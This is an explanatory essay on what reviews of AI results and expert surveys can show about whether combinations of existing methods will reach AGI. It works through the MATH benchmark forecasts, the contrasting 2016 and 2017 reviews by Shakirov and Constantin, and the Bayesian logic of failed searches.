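# What surveys of current AI can and cannot show about what combinations of existing methods will achieve

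## What does it mean to say that existing AI methods will not be enough?

People who follow artificial intelligence (AI) often try to judge how far its present techniques can go, either by reviewing what current systems can and cannot do or by asking experts. Either method may lead them to conclude confidently that the known techniques will never reach some ability, however engineers combine them, or that they certainly will. The ability in dispute is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Such conclusions are often unclear, so one has to work out what they mean before asking whether the evidence supports them.

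In May 2025 The New York Times quoted Nick Frosst, a founder of the AI company Cohere, on the prospects for AGI: "The technology we're building today is not sufficient to get there." In the passage as Slashdot reprinted it, his reason was that current systems take in words and predict the next most likely word, or do the same with pixels, which is very different from what people do. Whether Frosst was right depends on what "the technology" covers.

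A neural network, as Sarah Constantin explains on the blog srconstantin, consists of nodes. Each node combines numbers from the nodes before it according to weights and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. A large language model (LLM) is a big neural network that learns by predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text. Nearly all current LLMs use a 2017 design called the transformer. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights by rewarding good outcomes, so a model can learn from getting the final answer right without anyone showing it the steps. Search means trying many candidate moves or answers and keeping the best, as chess programs do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule.

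If "the technology" means a network that only learns to predict text, Frosst's claim may well be true, but little follows from it, because developers had already moved past such networks when Frosst spoke. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, got its reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, according to Stanford HAI's annual review of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026*. If "the technology" instead covers every system that anyone could assemble from language models, reinforcement learning, search, external memory and whatever else researchers had published by May 2025, the claim is much broader, and a remark about next-word prediction does not come close to establishing it.

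### Two kinds of survey

The word "survey" covers two sorts of evidence in this debate. One is the state-of-the-art review, which collects published results and benchmark scores to show what AI systems can do at a given date. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's report, for example, expresses each year's best score as a percentage of a human baseline. The results are uneven. Google's Gemini Deep Think scored a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. One audit that the report cites also found invalid questions in all nine benchmarks it examined, at rates from 2% to 42%. A single failure may mean little, because a model can miss a question for reasons that *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out, such as ambiguous wording or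 a fault in the software that extracts its answer.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares what five groups expect, from the heads of AI companies to forecasters with good records on political events. The questions these groups answered differ almost as much as their answers. In a 2023 poll, AI researchers gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better or more cheaply than people. They gave only a 20% chance by 2079 when asked about automating all occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The article concludes that the forecasts "neither rule in nor rule out" AGI arriving soon.

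A review describes systems that someone has built, and an expert survey reports opinions, so neither contains observations of a system that nobody has put together yet.

### Four claims

The verdicts that people draw from such evidence come in at least four versions:

1. Today's systems cannot do X.
2. Scaling today's systems (more computing power, data or model size, with the method unchanged) will not do X.
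3. No combination of existing methods will do X.
4. Nothing will do X before a given date.

We will call the third claim an insufficiency claim, and its opposite, that some combination of existing methods will do X, a sufficiency claim. A combination here can require a lot of engineering but not a new basic idea.

It is quite possible to hold the first claim alone. "Current AIs aren't AGI. But I don't know why," runs one of the *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an essay from around that model's release. Someone who does not know what is missing can hardly be sure that known methods will fail to supply it. Yet people slide from one claim to another without noticing. When 76% of respondents to a poll by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubted that scaling would produce AGI, as The Decoder reported, the Times passage turned this into doubt about "the methods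 used to build today's technology". (The poll was part of a wider consultation that, by the account of Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, drew on 475 researchers.)

Competition mathematics shows how much it can matter to slide from saying that current models fall short to saying that existing methods will not be enough. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, March 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from high-school contests. The language models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored between 3.0% and 6.9%, which showed that those models fell short. To judge whether existing methods would be enough, they extrapolated a trend. Making GPT-2 fifteen times larger had raised its score only from 5.4% to 6.9%, and if accuracy kept rising with the logarithm of model size, a score of 40% would take about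 10<sup>35</sup> parameters (adjustable weights). They also had their best model write out its working before answering, and its score fell to 5.3%. They concluded that if trends continued, strong performance would require "conceptual and algorithmic breakthroughs".

Fifteen months later, a Google model called Minerva scored 50.3%. It had 540 billion parameters, fewer than the extrapolated number by a factor of about 10<sup>23</sup>. The claim about scaling still held up rather well, since Google's starting point, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored only 8.8%. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) trained that model further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages, and it scored 33.6% when it wrote out its steps. They reached 50.3% by having it attempt each problem 64 times and taking the most common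 answer.

The 2021 results were good evidence about the effect of size, but very poor evidence about what size, specialised data, written-out steps and voting would do together. Even the experiment with written-out steps misled anyone who took it as a verdict on the technique. Hendrycks and colleagues did not take it that way. They suspected that early mistakes were spoiling the rest of the solution, and thought that more reliable models might benefit from writing out their steps.

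### What a testable claim has to state

An insufficiency claim can be perfectly respectable, but it needs several parts before anyone can check it.

The claim that existing AI methods will not be enough needs to specify a task and a pass mark. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Some months later, when AI was proving dozens of theorems, the author thought the prediction had clearly failed, but on trying to score it found the matter "more ambiguous than I assumed". The pass mark should also specify how often the system must succeed and how much computing it may use. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability that a model solves a task within a fixed computing budget. A task is out of reach if that probability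 is near zero and reliably solvable if it is above a chosen threshold, with a wide band between. The same Minerva network's scores differ by almost seventeen points between one attempt per problem and 64.

Sceptics sometimes resist naming a test of their claim. In the exchange headed *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, one participant challenges them to build a benchmark that AI will not pass until some crucial innovation arrives, and observes that people keep trying but AI keeps passing their benchmarks. Another replies that language models do well because the tests used are the ones that are easy to mark, and those that are hard to mark go unused. This reply has some merit, but it doesn't provide a result that would show existing methods are enough.

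The claim also needs a cut-off date for "existing", and limits on scale and engineering. Without a limit on scale, the 2021 extrapolation implies that 10<sup>35</sup> parameters would have been enough for 40% on MATH. Engineering matters because the software around an unchanged model can change its results substantially. In an autumn 2025 tournament for forecasting programs, the five best beat the same models without such software by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so *AI forecasting in 2026* estimates that good surrounding software is worth about nine months of model progress.

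The claim also needs a deadline. "A forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast," as State of AI Report's *Predictions* puts it in a review of its own misses. The exact date can matter. Minerva's result came out on 30 June 2022, the day a forecasting contest scored its question about MATH, and *AI Forecasting One Year In* notes how much that single day changed the outcome. The following year's question, which *AI Forecasting Two Years In* restates, is a good model for the wording: the highest accuracy that anyone had credibly claimed for any machine-learning system by 30 June 2023.

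That question rightly leaves the method open, because it is about progress. A complete claim that existing methods will not be enough might read, "With 95% probability, no system that uses only methods published by the end of 2026, and at most a hundred times the computing power of the largest training run to date, will score 90% on this benchmark by the end of 2030, even with two hundred engineers working on it." Few published claims are nearly this specific.

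### Stretching the words afterwards

If nobody defines the terms beforehand, both sides can adjust them once the result is in. AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), a collection of published arguments, takes "current methods" to mean known techniques involving no "qualitatively new ideas", but acknowledges that it has not defined the term precisely. It is debatable whether Minerva involved such an idea. Lewkowycz and colleagues called their training data the main novelty, and most people would not count more data as a new idea. Four years later, *Investigating LLM's Problem Solving Capability* (2026) gives most of the credit to chain of thought (writing out the steps) and to picking among many sampled answers. In Google's figures, the larger improvement came with the extra data, though the figures do not isolate what the written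 steps contributed.

The wording of the 2021 verdict leaves open whether the predicted breakthrough has arrived. A defender can say that it has, because the papers that the Minerva team cited for chain-of-thought prompting and majority voting date from 2022. A critic can answer that Hendrycks and colleagues had already tried written-out steps, and that counting votes is hardly a conceptual advance.

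Constantin, who argued in 2017 that human-level AI would take a conceptual breakthrough, did better than most by giving examples in advance. Constantin counted neural networks and backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust the weights) as major advances, and particular network designs as minor ones. The transformer is a network design, so it looks minor on that scale, but *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, lists it among the landmarks. The same list dates chain of thought to 2024, two years after Minerva used it, presumably because developers began training models to reason at length in 2024.

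People disagree even about which systems count as LLMs. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten holds that LLMs are intrinsically limited but that current AIs "are no longer LLMs"; another describes the same systems as LLMs that developers now train in additional ways. Under the first usage, "LLMs will never do X" can't be proved wrong, because any system that does X can be called something other than an LLM. People who think existing methods are enough can protect their claim in a similar way, by calling any new invention that turns out to be needed a tweak.

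### Can, and by when

The fourth claim on the list covers every method, including those nobody has thought of, but only up to a date, so it is logically independent of the third. Known methods might be enough, but nobody might combine them successfully until 2060. Or they might not be enough, and someone might think of the missing idea next spring.

People often argue that language models cannot become AGI, so AGI needs a new paradigm, so AGI is far off. An Astral Codex Ten essay accepts the premise for the sake of argument but disputes the last step. It uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the remaining wait is likely to resemble the wait so far. If *t* years have passed since the last advance of a given size, the chance of another within *s* years is *s*/(*t* + *s*). The transformer was nine years old in 2026, which gives an even chance of an equally large advance within nine years and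 a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, dated to 2010, the chance is even within sixteen years and 25% within about five.

This is enough to show that AGI could need a new idea without being decades away. The dates themselves are less reliable, because they depend on what counts as a "breakthrough", which is vague. If AGI needs only another step like that of 2024, the estimate is an even chance of that step within two years. If it needs a step like the multi-layer networks of 1967, the estimate is an even chance within 59 years. Developing a new idea may also take time. The Times passage that quoted Frosst said the idea "could arrive tomorrow" but that the industry would probably need years to develop it. Astral Codex Ten replies that most of the five years from the transformer to ChatGPT went on scaling up, which the laboratories have now done. That may be right,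 but it is only one case, and a new method might need different hardware or data.

### What it takes to license a probability

Evidence supports a claim, as meant here, when it justifies the probability that the speaker attaches to the claim. Near-certainty therefore requires much stronger evidence than a leaning does. To move from 70% to 95%, a reasoner needs evidence that is about eight times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, since the odds have to rise from 7:3 to 19:1. Low benchmark scores are seldom that strong as evidence. The 2021 scores on the MATH benchmark, for example, would have been just as low whether Minerva was fifteen months or fifteen years away.

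The forecasters in the contest on MATH gave full probability distributions, so their error can be measured. Their central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the actual result, 50.3%, was far out in the tail of their distribution. *AI Forecasting One Year In* reports that the contest's software limited how wide some distributions could be, but that a separately commissioned forecast for 2026, made without that limit, was also too cautious, since the 2022 result was already at about its 75th percentile. By January 2025 the best score was 94.8%, the figure used to resolve Barnett's (2021) question, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*. It was reasonable in 2021 to lean towards expecting slow progress, but the available evidence did not justify so much confidence.

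Claims that existing methods will be enough have to meet the same standard. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, complains that the journalist Ezra Klein declares AGI to be nearly here "with too much certainty" (Marcus, in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*). The complaint would be just as fair against someone equally certain of the opposite. Agreement among researchers does not justify that certainty either. If three quarters of researchers each think it 60% likely that known methods will fall short, a poll will show a large majority, but each person in that majority is still only 60% confident.

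## How did two reviews of the same results reach opposite forecasts?

Shakirov (2016), in *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence*, surveyed the best published results in language, vision, speech and games, and concluded that superhuman AI was "reasonably possible even within next 5 to 10 years". He thought the experts who disagreed were relying on experience and had not analysed the trends, and said he would like to see a paper like his that reached a different conclusion.

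Constantin came close to supplying one about nine months later, in January 2017, though she wasn't replying to him. Her review covers many of the same tasks, and she found "no empirical evidence" that then-current deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) was heading for general AI in the near future. In February she went further and argued that human-level AI would require a conceptual breakthrough.

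### The results side by side

| Task | Shakirov | Constantin |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising images (ImageNet) | Error down from 25.8% in 2011 to 3.6% in 2015; people 5.1% | A jump in 2012, then a levelling-off (later corrected) |
| Translation (BLEU score, out of 100) | English–French 37.5, English–German 26.5 | English–French 40.4, English–German 26.3 |
| Speech recognition | Error on noisy speech down from 67.9% to 21.8% in a year; people 11.8% | Error of 6.3% on phone conversations; people still well ahead |
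| Atari and Go | Early general intelligence in very small worlds | Superhuman at many Atari games; steady gains in Go from ever more hardware |
| Predicting text (perplexity) | 24.2 on a standard test | Not used |

BLEU scores a translation by counting how many words and short phrases it shares with a human reference. Constantin compared the BLEU scores of Google's new neural system with those of the winners of translation contests in 2008 and 2012 and saw no improvement, but the contests had used other languages, such as Arabic and Chinese. Shakirov lists a score of 56.4 for Arabic to English on material from the 2012 contest, where Constantin says the best entry scored about 40. If those two scores are comparable, translation had improved a lot and she had missed it.

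Shakirov trusted BLEU too much in the other direction. He reports a neural network that scored 40.1 on Chinese to English, where human translators scored 35.8. Its designers had taken an existing network that scored 33.2 and retrained it to maximise its BLEU score directly, so the higher score is weak evidence of how well it translates. Constantin did notice that BLEU might be a poor guide, because human judges rated Google's new translations 60% to 87% better than the old ones.

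Shakirov expected machines to reach human level on speech within the year. They had already done so on one of his four tests, with an error rate of 5.0% compared with 8.1% for people, although he wrote that they had not. Constantin used a different test and saw steady progress, with machines still far from human level.

Constantin changed her mind about image recognition. She first wrote that progress was slowing, because accuracy was rising by less each year. Readers persuaded her that this was an artefact of the scale, since accuracy cannot exceed 100% and gains must shrink as it gets close. In a follow-up post, she plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises in a straight line when errors fall by a constant percentage each year, and ImageNet progress looked linear. Shakirov's figures confirm this. The error rate fell by 10.5 percentage points in 2012 and by only 3.1 in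 2015, but the yearly cuts from 2012 to 2015 were 41%, 27%, 41% and 46% of the previous year's error rate.

So the two reviews ended up agreeing about images. Constantin now expected that doing the same thing with more computing power would bring steady gains "in narrow AI performance, at least for a while". She did not become more optimistic about general AI, which was consistent, because her doubts about it had never depended on error rates on photographs.

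The two reviews agreed about the programs' scores in games but disagreed about what the programs had learned. Shakirov called AlphaGo, which had just beaten a Go champion, "a powerful AGI in it's own very simple world", and thought that a version that could handle continuous actions and hard real-world tasks would be a real AGI. Constantin watched a network play Breakout, the Atari game in which a bat bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The network had discovered the best strategy, which is to tunnel through the bricks and let the ball bounce around behind them. But its bat jerked about and did not wait where the ball was going to land, so she concluded that it had not grasped the law of reflection. She called this "*creative* learning but not *conceptual* learning". The inference is shaky because Breakout doesn't penalise unnecessary movement, so even a player who understood reflection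 perfectly would have no reason to keep the bat still, provided it reached the ball in time.

### What Shakirov had to assume

Nothing in the results gets anyone to superhuman AI by 2026 without further premises. Shakirov relied on two.

The first concerns perplexity, which measures how well a network predicts the next word. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the network's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely words. Shakirov reasoned that a network that produces text that is inconsistent in any sense must have assigned too much probability to the wrong words, so its perplexity can still fall. Once perplexity was low enough, he argued, common sense and coherent argument would follow as "a mere consequence". He thought this might well happen in 2016.

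This is true in the limit, because a perfect predictor of what sensible people write would write sensibly. But the argument doesn't establish how much nonsense remains at a perplexity of 15 or 10, the values he was forecasting. Perplexity averages over every word, and most words are easy to predict. A network can do very well on average and still get wrong the few words that matter most to an argument.

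The forecast rested on very little data. One language model's perplexity had improved from 38 to 27 when its designers made it four times wider. Shakirov expected a perplexity below 20 from another fourfold widening and below 15 from an eightfold one. If each fourfold widening cuts perplexity by the same ratio, the results would be about 19 and 16, so the second is slightly worse than he predicted.

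He also compared the networks with people. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had estimated human uncertainty about English text at between roughly 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. Shakirov converted the lower bound into a perplexity of 11.8 per word (2<sup>0.648 × 5.5</sup>, with 5.5 characters to a word), but said that real human perplexity might be much higher. The same formula gives about 142 for the upper bound. The comparison is loose because texts differ in difficulty, but by this measure the networks of 2016, at 24 or 27, were already within the human range. They still lacked common sense, which counts against the premise.

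For his second premise, Shakirov divided the cortex roughly by function. He assigned 15% each to low-level vision, recognising images and actions, tracking objects, and speech, and 10% to reinforcement learning. These functions total 70%, and he held that neural networks already performed all of them at about human level. Another 10% controls movement, which he thought inessential because people born without limbs develop normal intelligence. He assigned the last 20% to complex reasoning, tool use and language. Because the cortex has much the same structure throughout, he saw no particular reason why the remaining 30% should be harder than the first 70%.

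The 70% was generous, since people were still ahead on three of his four speech tests. The larger problem is inferring that tasks are similarly difficult because similar brain tissue performs them. A chimpanzee's cortex follows much the same plan as ours, yet chimpanzees see very well and do no algebra. This could count in Shakirov's favour, since it suggests that more of the same tissue is enough to produce reasoning, but it doesn't show how much more is needed and so gives no basis for predicting a date.

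He nevertheless made a forecast. Human-level image recognition had come less than three years after the network that transformed the ImageNet competition, so he expected human-level reasoning less than three years after the first neural chatbot to outdo Cleverbot, an older chat program. The paper on that chatbot appeared in 2015, so his forecast implied human-level reasoning by 2018 at the latest.

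### What Constantin had to assume

Constantin's February post on srconstantin relies on a distinction between percepts and concepts. A percept is a cluster of data points that resemble each other by some measure, such as images that look roughly like a stick figure. A concept stays the same when the form of the raw data changes. Suppose a system receives images of 64 by 64 pixels and has identified the ones that show men. If it then gets a camera with 128 by 128 pixels, it has to find the same men in the new data, and anything it believed about all men should still hold. People do this without noticing. Constantin thought that nobody knew how to express this in the language of machine learning, and that human-level AI would need it.

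She supported this with an argument from Bayesian networks, which represent beliefs as linked probabilities. An ordinary neural network is a simplified relative that stores a single number for each connection, where the full probabilistic version stores a distribution. Nobody knew a general way to make Bayesian networks assign and update probabilities for statements such as "all men are mortal". She argued that if we can't solve a problem with the more general tool, we don't know how to solve it with the restricted one either.

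Constantin's argument fails because its premise is about what researchers know how to do, not what the tools can do. If something is impossible for every member of a class, it is impossible for every member of a subclass. But researchers who don't know how to solve a problem for a whole class may still know how to solve it for part of that class. There is no general formula in radicals for equations of the fifth degree, yet *x*<sup>5</sup> = 32 is easy to solve. She partly conceded the point in the post, after a reader observed that one standard algorithm provably works on feedforward neural networks but not on Bayesian networks in general. Perhaps, she wrote, neural networks were a restricted domain in which the problem was easier. She also made an exception for "considerations of efficiency and scale", which is a very large exception because efficiency and scale are the main advantages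 of neural networks.

A network might also learn concepts during training without anyone understanding how. Constantin recognized this possibility but found it unlikely. She thought image networks worked because their designers had built in some real understanding of vision, and she compared hoping to get intelligence "by accident" from very big networks to hoping to get a cancer cure by accident from huge amounts of biological data. Her hunch is reasonable, but the February forecast depends mostly on it, and no benchmark in the January review provides evidence for or against it. She also didn't name a task that a network could pass only if it had concepts, so it was hard to see what would change her mind.

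### How confident is "confident"?

Constantin returned to the subject in October 2017, in the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017), which argued that no agreed sign would announce AGI in advance. She thought AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, and she objected to the prediction that strong AI would arrive in five to ten years, "requiring no concepts not in already-published papers as of 2017". She wrote, "I feel confident that this is not true."

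Some of her reasons were new. Performance on most benchmarks was rising in step with computing power, which made her wonder whether the algorithms invented since backpropagation had made much difference. Networks were very bad at applying what they had learned on one problem to another. And she had an intuition, influenced by cognitive science, that intelligence needs something more "model-like" than pattern recognition. She also said that new papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. This suggests that her expectations for the current year were about right, but it is little evidence about the accuracy of her expectations for the next ten years.

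One reply asked what probability she had in mind. Its writer had until recently spread 95% of the probability for AGI almost evenly over the coming century, which gives the next ten years less than a 10% chance. The writer asked whether she was claiming something lower, or was confident "the way people were certain (~80%) Hillary Clinton would win". Her comment had given no figure, and in it she admitted that her guesses contradicted each other whenever people pressed her for dates.

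Constantin's October statement denied that AGI would both arrive within the window and need no new concepts. The flat distribution in the reply gives the years from the fifth to the tenth less than 5% in total, even without considering whether new concepts are needed. The statement sounds like a claim that existing methods are insufficient, but a person could be 95% confident that the prediction was false because of the dates alone, with no opinion about the limits of neural networks. The more committed February claim is that if strong AI comes within a century or so, a conceptual breakthrough will be the reason.

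Another reply addressed the substance and suggested that people might be able to build neural networks that learn the kind of structured model she thought was missing.

### Ten years on

Shakirov's short-range predictions failed. He predicted that chatbots able to tell a reasonable story and answer with common sense would appear in 2016, which was about six years early if ChatGPT is the first that qualifies. He also predicted human-level reasoning by 2018, and it did not arrive by then.

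Shakirov's main forecast is harder to judge because he stated it with different strengths. In one place he gives human-level AI a "reasonably high probability" within ten years, in another he says there are "many good arguments" that someone will build it by then, and in a third he says it is enough that "we are seriously unsure". When the ten years ran out in 2026, no system had clearly matched people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so the strong version looks wrong. The weak version has held up well. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* reports that in early 2026 many experts suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, whom Shakirov quotes as the pessimist, had spoken of hundreds of years.

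Shakirov also chose the right measure to watch, how well models predict text, which Constantin left out. The systems that changed the field learned by predicting text, and much of their apparent common sense came from getting better at it. Developers later trained these models in other ways too, so that common sense was not quite the "mere consequence" of better prediction that Shakirov expected.

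Constantin was most wrong about language. In January she speculated that deep learning might suit sensory data, such as images and sound, better than symbols. The language benchmarks she had found seemed to support this, because deep learning had brought no visible jump on word analogies, picking out the sentence that answers a question, or spotting paraphrases. But some of the top systems on those tests did not use deep learning, so the curves largely tracked other methods. Within a few years language was the area of greatest progress. That progress also made her point about generalisation outdated, because a single language model could take on many tasks that used to need separate programs.

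Her October claim is still open, since its ten years end in October 2027.

### Was the transformer a new idea?

Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, four months after Constantin argued that AI needed a breakthrough. If the transformer was that breakthrough, she was right that AI needed one, and it came within months.

The transformer probably wasn't a major advance by her own scale, on which backpropagation was major and a new network design was minor. She counted even the neural Turing machine, which gives a network a memory it can read from and write to, as minor. Most of the transformer's parts were already in use. Attention, which lets a network give more weight to the parts of its input that matter most for the next step, was common in translation systems, and Shakirov's review mentions it. The image networks he discusses already used shortcut connections between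 layers. The designers' boldest change was to stop reading text one word at a time and carrying a running summary along, as earlier language networks did. The transformer processes all the words together, which suits graphics chips much better.

An idea can have large consequences and still be minor in Constantin's sense, because she ranked ideas by kind. It is fairer to hold her to that standard than to rank ideas by their consequences, which we can only do afterwards and which would make every idea that worked major.

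By that measure, she was partly right. She had also written that strong AI was very unlikely without at least minor advances, and the field did need at least one. The progress of language models has so far not supported her stronger claim, that strong AI would take an advance on the scale of backpropagation. That claim could still prove correct if those models stall short of AGI.

The cut-off date also matters. The transformer dates from June 2017, so it counts as new relative to the February post, which is a point in Constantin's favour. If the cut-off is October, the transformer is one of the existing methods that she was confident would not be enough. So is the technique of training a network on people's preferences between its outputs, which also dates from June 2017 and later helped to turn text predictors into usable chatbots.

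None of this counts much against Shakirov, who never said that the methods of 2016 were sufficient. He listed about a dozen recent proposals, including memory networks and new ways of training very deep networks, and said that many of them might revolutionise the field, "but we don't know yet which ones". He expected small ideas to keep arriving quickly because the field had far more researchers and money than before. Constantin was waiting for one large idea and saw no sign of it. Both could be right about AGI arriving by a given date, because a breakthrough can come soon. They disagreed mostly about how large the missing ideas were, and neither had measured that.

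### What Constantin took back

Constantin has since changed her mind, but about something slightly different. Her post *Rethinking AI* dates from about the end of May or the start of June 2024. She writes in it that she will be at LessOnline and Manifest "this week", and Manifold's *Come to Manifest 2024 (June 7-9 in Berkeley)* gives 31 May as the start of LessOnline.

There she withdraws the view in a post from April 2023 and does not mention the 2017 posts. The LessWrong discussion of Constantin's *Why I am not an AI doomer* (2023) gives a good idea of what the post said. According to one reader, she expected AGI that pursues its own goals to take more than ten years, because she doubted that current research would give AI adequate models of the world, a grasp of cause and effect, or goals that survive a change in how it represents things. The last doubt restates the pixel argument of 2017,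 now with the example of a chess program that cannot use what it knows when the board is shown in a different format. One reader answered that you can connect a chess network to a vision network. Another replied that you then have two AIs and some connecting code, and that the chess network still can't read pictures. Both were correct, but the second reader's point establishes a limit only on the chess network, because the combined system does play chess from pictures.

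In 2024 Constantin wrote that her argument had rested mostly on doubt that modern machine-learning models were on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human intelligence. She no longer had that doubt, and thought the industry would probably create minds as fully intelligent as ours "sooner-or-later".

This retraction also undercuts the 2017 forecast, but the reasons she gives are mostly about money and people. She had assumed that nobody would pay to train robots with AI, but then investors put $675 million into one robotics company. She had also assumed that researchers with unorthodox ideas about AGI could not get funding, and found that they could. She now expects that if the right way to build more powerful AI is something most of the industry isn't yet doing, someone will get an adequate chance to try it. All of this is consistent with the view that a new idea is still missing.

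She still thought that no current model had whatever makes people and other mammals pursue goals, and that a language model trained only on digital data would not invent molecular nanotechnology. She also offered to bet that, however good AlphaFold (Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes) became, no drug would reach clinical trials without some test-tube experiment before the animal tests. With that last prediction she named an event that would prove her wrong, which she had not done in the February 2017 post.

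## Can failing to find a working combination show that none exists?

When Constantin reported in 2017 that she could find no evidence of progress towards general AI, she was relying on the argument that people had looked and found nothing. Someone who has spent an hour searching a small flat for a passport can be fairly sure that it is somewhere else, but an hour's search of a national library would show very little. The argument against untried combinations of AI methods has the same form, so its strength depends on how many of the possible combinations people have tried, and how well they tried them.

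### How many combinations are there?

Suppose there are 50 existing methods worth combining. They form 1,225 pairs, 19,600 triples and 2,118,760 sets of five. If the order in which a system applies its methods matters, each set of five has 120 possible orders, which gives about 254 million designs, and engineers still have to choose a scale and training data for each. Fifty is a modest number, and *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on economic models of invention, calculates that 266 ideas have about as many possible combinations as the observable universe has atoms.

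Now suppose that researchers pick 1,000 of the sets of five at random, test each one properly, and all of them fail. If a share *p* of the sets works, the chance that all 1,000 fail is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. So the researchers can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.3% of the sets work. But 0.3% of 2,118,760 is more than 6,300 sets, and a single working set would refute the claim that no combination is sufficient.

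A sceptic can reasonably reply that most combinations are worthless, and that nobody needs to test them to know it. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) recounts a story about an early seminar where the economist Paul Romer presented calculations of this kind. Another economist, George Akerlof, reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream".

Researchers also don't choose at random. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who thought that useless combinations never even enter an inventor's mind. Good judgement about what to try greatly improves the odds. If exactly one set of five works, 1,000 random tests have a 0.05% chance of including it. But suppose experts can list the 2,000 most promising sets, and the list has an 80% chance of containing the one that works. Then 1,000 tests chosen at random from that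 list have a 40% chance of including it.

Having many options does not by itself make success likely. If all 50 methods lack something that combining them cannot supply, every set will fail, whether there are two million or two billion. Even a high expected number of working sets does not mean that any are likely to exist. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that no set works and a 1% chance that 50,000 do should expect 500 working sets on average, while being 99% confident that there are none. It is therefore as much a mistake to conclude that some combination must work because there are so many as to conclude that none will because people have tried many.

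### How much does a failed search prove?

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the dependence on the search explicit. Let *s* be the chance that the search so far would have found a sufficient combination if there is one. If there is none, the search is bound to fail, and if there is one, it fails with probability 1 − *s*. For someone who begins at 50%, the probability that a sufficient combination exists, given that nobody has found one, is

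0.5(1 − *s*) / [0.5(1 − *s*) + 0.5] = (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*).

| Chance that the search would have succeeded (*s*) | Probability that a combination exists, after failure | Probability that none exists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.9 | 9% | 91% |
| 0.95 | 5% | 95% |

A failed search is therefore some evidence that no working combination exists whenever *s* is above zero, contrary to the slogan that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. But when the search is weak, its failure provides little evidence, lowering a 50% estimate that a working combination exists by only three points.

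The required value of *s* also depends on how likely someone thought a sufficient combination was before the search. Someone who started at 20% needs *s* to be about 0.79 to become 95% confident that none exists, and someone who started at 80% needs about 0.99. If *s* is 0.1 and a sceptic ends up 95% confident that none exists, the sceptic must have been about 94.5% confident before considering the search. Almost all of that confidence came from something other than the search, and it would be better to argue about its source.

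*s* also depends on how many combinations would work. In the example of 1,000 random tests, the chance of at least one success is 38% if 1,000 of the sets work and 5% if 100 do. The failures are therefore reasonable evidence that working combinations are not plentiful, but almost no evidence that none exists, which is what an insufficiency claim asserts.

Someone must also have tried the right combination in a way that would have shown it works. For example, when Hendrycks and colleagues had their model write out its steps in 2021, its score fell, but the technique later became a standard way of raising scores. If there is a 60% chance that someone has tried a working combination, and a 50% chance that such a trial would have been large and careful enough to succeed, *s* is only 0.3.

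### Can anyone estimate *s*?

If researchers can tell which combinations are promising, their chance of finding one that works is far higher than the share of all combinations they have tested. A better way to estimate that chance would be to collect combinations that eventually worked, note when the last ingredient of each became available, and count how many of them researchers found within, say, three years. But this estimate would be too high, because the sample leaves out working combinations that nobody has found, even after twenty years.

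One could instead borrow a method from ecologists, who estimate the size of an animal population by marking some animals and seeing how many of them turn up in a second catch. If two research groups each find twenty working designs and ten are the same, then each group has apparently found about half of the working designs. But this method assumes that the groups work independently, and research groups read the same papers and hire each other's staff. They therefore tend to find and miss the same designs, which again makes the estimate of the share already found too high.

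There is some real evidence on how much a narrow search misses. Teng (2025), in *Innovation through Recombination*, broke anti-allergic drugs down into functional groups, the standard chemical units that give a molecule its properties. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79% were new combinations of groups that earlier drugs had already used, and 13% introduced a new group. The 79% splits into 35% that used only groups the firm had used before and 44% that took at least one from another firm's earlier work. A firm that confined itself to its own stock would thus have missed more than half of these combinations. An AI laboratory that fails with its own favourite techniques is in a similar position, and its failure should count for much less than the failure of the whole field. (The 79% itself is not the chance that recombination will solve a given problem, because Teng's data cover drugs that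 firms patented and leave out searches that came to nothing.)

Philosophers who have considered this question look at the research community. Dellsén, in *Realism and the Absence of Rivals*, argues that the likelihood of an undetected rival to a theory depends on how scientists organise their work and how long the theory has been around. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* suggests signs that a field has exhausted its options, including long stability despite vigorous attempts to find alternatives, and funding for unfashionable views. Constantin once thought nobody would fund unorthodox AI researchers, but later discovered that they could get money. By this standard, if their projects now get a fair trial and still fail, that is better evidence that no working combination exists than the lack of results from the years when she thought they couldn't get funding.

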